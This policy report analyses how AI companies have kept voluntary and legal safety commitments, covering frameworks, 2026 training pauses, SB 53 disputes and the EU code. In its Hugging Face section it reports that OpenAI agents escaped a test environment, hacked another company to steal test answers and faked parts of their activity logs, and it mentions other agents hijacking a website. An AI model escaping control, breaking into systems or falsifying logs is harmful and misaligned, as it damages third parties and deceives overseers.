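Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they made no such models. Google, Microsoft and Meta set up programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but the news site Transformer reported in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that these excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so loosely worded that the programmes arguably fulfilled it, which is close to symbolic compliance. A yes-or-no indicator for internal testing also gives the same score to months of work as to the single week in which OpenAI reportedly rushed through its tests of GPT-4o.

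Self-interest explains much of the pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also a form of advertising. All of them also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum, because membership of a government consortium was enough. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list. But no company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, even though this would have been cheap and good for its image. Wang and colleagues found several of the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell what would fulfil them.

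#### Did the promises change anything?

The study has no baseline, so it cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. Suppose one company scores 80 per cent but would have scored 75 without signing, and another scores 40 but would have scored 10. The promise changed the second company's behaviour more, despite its lower score. To measure the effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

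The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. There are at least three plausible reasons:

- The early signatories may have been more committed to the promises.
- They may have had more money and staff for testing, and for writing about it.
- The White House may have started with companies that already did this kind of work. Wang and colleagues favour something like this, suggesting that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

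Extra time is a less likely reason, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended.

Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for large AI developers, and these six averaged 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, was a much smaller company and scored 36.7 per cent, the same as four of the companies that signed in September. Inflection's score is a reason to doubt that early signing itself reflects greater commitment, but this is evidence from only one company.

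Expected regulation could explain the early signatories' conduct just as well as legitimacy could. President Biden's administration was working on an executive order about AI when the companies signed, and President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, just after the period the study covers. Scoring the same companies again on the same indicators would show whether they kept their promises once federal regulation looked less likely.

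### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, reports that twelve have published one and names six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

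The promise required little of some companies. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit, points to a framework the company had published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. The companies that wrote their first framework after Seoul are better evidence that the promise mattered. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. However, a public deadline and a list of signatories put each company's reputation at risk, and writing a document is much easier than delaying a model, so the companies could have kept the promise without believing that governments had any right to make decisions for them.

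A company can publish a safety framework without following it. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests, although it had committed to sharing its results. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 also exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, which xAI published in August, left those thresholds out.

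#### Can anyone tell when a company breaks its framework?

The xAI case is unusually clear because the draft contained thresholds that outsiders could check. Most frameworks are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent.

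The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and they concede that judging how well a passage meets a criterion is subjective. The ranking also warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Their finding about wording matters more for compliance. Suppose one company writes, "We will stop training if the model completes more than 60 per cent of our hacking tests." Another writes, "We may consider pausing, as appropriate, if risks become severe." If both models complete 70 per cent of the tests and both companies carry on training, the first has broken its promise, but the second may have kept its promise by briefly considering a pause. Most of the frameworks use language like the second company's for decisions about pausing, and none scored 25 per cent or more for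 defining how much risk the company would accept. OpenAI's framework gives the company's leadership the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

A company could have an honest reason for vague wording, since nobody yet knows which tests best predict harm and a fixed threshold might block a harmless model. But the same wording also protects a company that never meant to restrain itself, and that protection matters more where [a statute can penalise a company for breaking its own framework]. A record with no proven breaches is therefore weak evidence of willing compliance.

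Firm wording does not prove commitment either. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they publish. For example, a company that never expects to build a model capable of designing a virus can promise to restrict access to one without giving anything up.

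### Companies that rewrote their own rules

A company that wrote its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks and found that both companies had weakened some commitments.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside specialists would test its safeguards | The company may show outside specialists unredacted versions of its publications |
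| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold was a substantial speed-up of AI research, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is a substantial speed-up compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversaw decisions | An "appropriate governance function" oversees them |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors' risks | It may justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models |

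Neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were improving their commitments or backing away from them. The companies may have learned that the original commitments were badly designed, and may have strengthened their internal practices while simplifying their public documents.

OpenAI did give a reason when it revised its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company added that it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic had a similar clause, reasoning that its own model would add little risk if competitors' models were already as dangerous.

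Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic stopped committing to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining this change at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind.

These clauses suggest that the companies regard their promises as conditional on their rivals' conduct, as Levi's theory of contingent consent would predict. They also create a danger that Levi's taxpayers do not face to the same degree. If every company measures acceptable risk against its competitors, then when one lowers its standard, all the others can lower theirs and still truthfully say that they followed their frameworks.

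Explaining a revision is part of fair procedure, but it normally matters because an authority owes reasons to the people it governs. Here the company both sets the rule and is bound by it. A good explanation may help the public trust Anthropic or help its staff accept the new policy, but it does not show that Anthropic would follow a rule written by someone else.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training, though no outside rule required them to. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, trains a model by rewarding successful results. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

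| Company | What it held back | Duration | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced in August | Its AI agents had hacked another company in July |
| Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed around the start of September | Two incidents reported in July |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
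| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

Of these, OpenAI's August pause comes closest to following a rule. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the technology site tbreak, OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own framework. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring raised the computing cost of the work it covered by about 20 per cent, and that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. But OpenAI could change the "critical" threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it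 was rewriting the framework at the time.

Self-interest could explain the pauses that followed incidents. A company whose agents break into other companies' computers risks lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of customers, so stopping for two weeks to fix the problem might be the most profitable choice even for managers who care nothing about safety. Self-interest could also explain OpenAI's second pause, which the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

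Outsiders also depend on the companies to learn about such pauses. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own. A company that kept training after a similar incident might have said nothing, in which case the known pauses overstate how often companies stop training after such incidents.

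#### The delay without an incident

Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain by immediate self-interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn its commitment to delay dangerous work when it lacked a significant lead. Anthropic therefore showed restraint it was no longer committed to, while xAI failed to make disclosures it had promised.

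Amodei gives a commercial reason for such conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talented recruits, and sometimes customers and good press, so other companies copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. If he is right, restraint can benefit a company commercially. Investors do not seem to have thought the delay ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). However, one morning's trading is poor evidence of motive, and investors could also have been reacting to other parts of the essay.

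Expected regulation is at least as plausible an explanation. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as demonstrating principles he wants Congress to enact, and calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington when he wrote. OpenAI has likewise asked for mandatory national safety requirements and supported four California bills while building voluntary standards with other laboratories. If a company expects a law, it gains by adopting its own version first, because legislators may copy that version and competitors would then have to catch up.

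Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve the next one, but Anthropic itself waits 14 days. This gap fits this explanation. A company that thought the longer wait was right might still refuse to adopt it alone, because its rivals would not be waiting.

Critics think such steps fall well short of what is needed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project call his essay a step in the right direction, but argue that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That would probably require international coordination, they argue, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Both could be right, since a six-week delay can use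 up much of one company's lead and still be far too short to make AI safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice for reasons that are not obvious from outside.

Legitimacy in Tyler's sense does not explain any of these pauses well, because no outside authority had told the companies to stop. The pauses do show that companies sometimes make sacrifices for safety when they face no specific penalty, so expected fines alone don't explain their behavior. They may also be motivated by reputation or concern about the danger itself, but neither motive would make a company obey a regulator whose order it thought pointless.

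### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies that are reluctant to slow down alone might agree to do it together, but an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called on AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. OpenAI's head Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

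Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the exchange was part of an illegal agreement to slow development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

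According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to private agreement among companies, which they say replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract or a shared timetable would be, and the later pauses came at different times and for different stated reasons.

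Even if the suit fails, it could discourage voluntary restraint. A developer that is willing to hold back if most of its rivals do needs some assurance that they will, and the suit makes it riskier to ask them. The suit also gives companies a legal reason to describe every pause as their own decision, so their public statements are poor evidence of whether they were counting on each other. A law that bound all of them would provide the assurance without a private agreement, so even a company that cares only about its market position has a reason to ask for such a law.

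## How have AI companies responded to binding safety laws?

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to keep some of the safety promises they used to make voluntarily. The companies have generally published the required documents. Critics accuse several of them of writing weak safety rules for themselves or ignoring the rules they wrote, but no regulator or court has publicly ruled on those accusations.

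### What California requires

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress called the risks behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

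Newsom then asked a working group of experts for advice, and the group published its recommendations in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach the group recommended. The government trusts companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the means to check their claims. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this approach. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

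The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue count as large and have extra duties. The table draws on O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year | Large developers |
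| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model | All covered developers; large ones add a summary of their risk assessment |
| Regularly send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company | Large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger | All covered developers |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

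Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this is too little to deter companies of this size, noting that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A developer that cared only about the fine would rarely delay a product to avoid it, so developers that comply with costly parts of SB 53 probably have other reasons.

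According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

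Companies therefore had a voice in SB 53, but it is hard to tell whether this made them more willing to comply, because lawmakers also gave way on several points. A company might accept the law because lawmakers listened to it or because it got much of what it wanted. The policing experiment about the music permit avoided this problem because the officer listened to the teenager but still refused.

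New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 lets companies choose most of the rules they must follow.

### Two sets of rules at Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but Gallagher thinks the company was minimising its legal obligations. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, and says Anthropic did not offer its detailed safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as the document the state would enforce. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

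A more charitable explanation is that a company's lawyers will remove ambitious promises from any document that could lead to a penalty. Keeping the two documents separate would then let Anthropic continue to set itself demanding goals. If so, the law did not crowd out Anthropic's voluntary goals, but it added little because the state could enforce only the less demanding document.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to delay dangerous work. Competition explains this better than legal liability does, because the commitment was in the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

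Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it also put Anthropic under "enormous" pressure to find that its models were not dangerous, because finding otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the same pressure exists under any law that lets a developer decide whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

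Auditors alone would not solve this problem. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework requires so little. Others see the law's flexibility as a strength. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that policymakers cannot yet define the best standards for such a fast-changing technology.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

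In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, called for such models to have safeguards against their own misconduct, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

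*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

The dispute is partly about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear, and Gallagher reports that two other commentators agreed. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that came out with the model, so it settled what the rule meant only when the rule was an obstacle to a release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it when they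 need to.

The other part of the dispute is about the model's abilities. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinions, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model can work independently. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI may have judged this honestly, but it had the incentive Karnofsky described, since the opposite conclusion would have required more safeguards.

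#### The missing risk tiers

The second set of allegations depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, a new document for legal purposes. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It would place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, and each tier required particular safeguards.

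In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

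OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private. The Midas Project used public documents, which can show what OpenAI left out of its reports but not what its staff did. If nobody assigned the tiers, the new framework looks like symbolic compliance, with one document for regulators and another for the engineers.

The size of the fine does not explain the omission well. Publishing four numbers for each model takes almost no effort, so even a small expected penalty should have persuaded OpenAI to do it. The company may have believed that the law did not require publication, or it may have overlooked its own promise. Deterrence theory could still explain the omission if a high tier would have committed OpenAI to expensive safeguards. The available evidence does not favour any one of these explanations.

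Neither allegation has led to a public finding. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### The Hugging Face investigation

California has sued OpenAI over a different matter, which SB 53's reporting rules did not cover. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment and were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

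Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report models that deceive them to get around controls, and the outside evaluator METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But according to Mission Local, the reporting duty applies only to incidents outside an evaluation, and these agents were being tested.

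OpenAI disclosed the attack even though SB 53 did not require it to. This is weak evidence of willing compliance, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

Incidents that no outsider had noticed are a better test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told the public about only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. If so, it disclosed at most about a third of them to the public. That figure could exaggerate how much OpenAI concealed, since some of the other incidents may have been trivial.

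OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, although no law required it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, even though it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. By choosing what outsiders may examine, a company can be open about how its models behaved without exposing its managers' decisions.

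#### The lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. He sued on 16 November under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its precautions. He is seeking a court order to change these practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is 400 times as large, so the court order and the loss of profits are probably the greater threat.

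The lawsuit could give companies a reason to keep their voluntary promises, but also to promise less. A developer that leaves an ambitious promise out of its SB 53 framework may still face a claim under an older law if it misleads customers about whether it is keeping that promise.

An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta had indeed disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The state could answer that OpenAI's incident was more serious, or that it had to start with one company. Any defendant also has good reason to call a lawsuit unfair, so the statement does not show how legitimate OpenAI's managers think the attorney general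 is.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI behaved during the investigation. The complaint says the company "thwarted" the inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and by sending mostly public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it engaged constructively and will continue to. No court has decided between these accounts.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

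On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to have better cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

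A year earlier, OpenAI had been trying to limit California's rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked the state not to duplicate the requirements of other democratic governments. The company supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

That earlier change is what Tyler's theory would predict of a company that respected the legislature, since it opposed a rule, lost, and then accepted the result. But self-interest could also explain the change. A company gives up little by supporting a law that has already passed, and continuing to attack the law could annoy the officials who enforce it.

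#### Changed conviction

OpenAI had a new reason to think that models could be dangerous before release, because its own had just attacked another company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company had already tightened its security, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company is more believable when it asks for a law requiring a precaution it has already paid for. Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct in February, welcomed the request because the idea that an unreleased model could do harm was still new to many policymakers.

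If OpenAI has changed its mind, it now agrees with more of the law's content, but it may be no more willing to obey California when it disagrees.

#### Reputation

The timing suggests that OpenAI also wanted to repair its reputation. Members of Congress were demanding its records, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for a law forcing companies to disclose such attacks. Asking for regulation let OpenAI present itself as part of the solution. The request was also fairly low-risk, because lawmakers had little time to act on it before California's legislative session ended.

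The proposed wording covered only conduct that could both get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An agent that took over a public website without reaching anything confidential would apparently not be covered. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

Besides the one request it made during a scandal, OpenAI supported two California laws in September on who may audit AI companies. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. OpenAI has also backed the New York and Illinois laws, which The Next Web describes as stronger than California's.

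#### Commercial advantage

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the necessary staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer rules. Kimura also thought the rules might be needed, so he didn't see commercial advantage as the whole explanation.

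Regulation would protect OpenAI from start-ups less than this suggests, because SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An advantage over large rivals is more plausible. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of some training, as The Next Web reported of OpenAI's new system, a rival that skips it can do 20 per cent more of that training for the same money. Once OpenAI has decided to pay for monitoring, it therefore benefits from a law that requires its competitors to do the same.

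A change in OpenAI's beliefs and its commercial advantage therefore reinforce each other, and either would lead it to make the same request. The two motives would lead to different behaviour if OpenAI's rivals refused to follow or if lawmakers proposed something that hurt OpenAI more than its competitors. For example, OpenAI's response to an outside limit on its fastest research would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a rule it already follows.

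### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and limit severe risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice describing one way to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

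The fines are much larger than California's. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent would be $600 million. Even with a one-in-five chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $120 million. That is more than enough to make the hypothetical developer from the beginning of this report give up $10 million in sales to finish its tests.

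Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil-society groups, could comment on successive drafts, and model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. If having a voice is enough to make companies accept a rule, they should have accepted this code.

Most large Western developers did sign, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but some signed with reservations and Meta refused.

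| Company | Decision in 2025 | What it said about the rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Cited the code when it asked California not to duplicate existing rules |
| Google | Signed | Warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe |
| Mistral | Signed | Its chief executive had joined a call to postpone parts of the Act a week earlier |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | Called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation |
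| Meta | Refused | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

Meta's objection that the code went beyond the Act comes closest to a dispute about legitimacy, because it implies that the drafters exceeded the authority lawmakers had given them. Its complaint about legal uncertainty is more about cost than legitimacy. In February 2025, months before the final version, Meta had said it would not sign the code as it then stood. The consultation did not persuade Meta to sign, but refusing to sign does not mean that it has broken the Act.

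xAI mostly objected to the content of the rules. It has also challenged a separate California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Sokhansanj, a commentator at the Institute for Law & AI, reports that xAI sued to block that law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and violates free speech, while OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries. A lawsuit of this kind is a form of resistance, but it also relies on a court's authority to decide.

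Mistral and Google signed the code despite their criticisms. They may have accepted a rule they disagreed with, but they also had practical reasons to sign. The Commission said it would place more trust in companies that followed the code, and that others might face more requests for information. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. For a company that must obey the Act anyway, signing may simply be the easiest way to show that it does.

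#### Before and after enforcement

The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A company that felt bound by the law should have started complying during that year, while one that cared only about fines could have waited until enforcement began. Early compliance does not prove that a company felt bound, however, because one that fears fines will also prepare in advance.

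In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both the European code and SB 53. That was nine months after the European duties began and three months before the Commission could enforce them. The timing fits deterrence slightly better than willing compliance. But OpenAI was already publishing safety reports under its older framework, and SB 53 had taken effect in January, so the European deadline may not have prompted the new framework.

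OpenAI left the risk tiers out of its public reports in June and July, and again in September, after the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August. The start of enforcement therefore did not change this part of its public reporting within the first month. It may have changed what OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office, because under the code developers send their full reports to that office and need not publish all of them.

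The Commission can now demand documents, test models and fine companies that give misleading answers. How quickly and fully companies respond will be better evidence of compliance than whether they signed the code, especially if Meta and the signatories receive similar requests. If Meta answered as fully as the others, its objection to the code would seem to have had little effect on its compliance with the law.

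### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has challenged the fairness of a government decision more directly than OpenAI or Meta has. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts have reached conflicting results on the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument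 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute concerns impartiality, since the California court found that officials had punished a critic, and correctability, since Anthropic could appeal. It does not show whether developers comply with safety rules. The designation did not require Anthropic to test a model or report an incident, and the company had wanted more limits on the use of its technology than the government would accept.

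If Anthropic believes that one agency has retaliated against it, the company may expect the same from safety regulators, much as people bring their general opinion of the police to each encounter with an officer. It might then tell regulators less about its models' weaknesses, for fear that they would use the information against it.

So far, Anthropic's distrust of the Pentagon does not seem to have turned it against regulation in general. In November, two months after the company lost in the appeals court, its chief executive still asked Congress for binding limits on AI development. Anthropic may distinguish between the Pentagon and Congress, or it may want the limits enough to accept an authority it does not fully trust. Its response to a safety order it opposed, from an agency outside the dispute, would better show whether its distrust extends beyond the Pentagon.

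## Would open-source developers follow rules they considered fair?

Some open-source developers would probably follow rules they considered fair, but nobody has tested whether perceived fairness makes them more likely to comply. Studies of the terms attached to open models show that developers often ignore those terms, usually without any sign of protest. A much smaller group deliberately works around rules it dislikes. Even a small group can undermine rules for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded a model can share it again.

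### Why fines and hearings both miss them

The main site for sharing open models is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Suppose one user in 100 breaks a safety rule and a regulator can catch and fine 1,000 of these 180,000 offenders a year. If the fine is $10,000, each offender's expected penalty is about $56 a year, probably less than an afternoon of safety testing would cost. The true figure would be lower still, because many developers use pseudonyms or live in countries whose courts would not help collect the fine.

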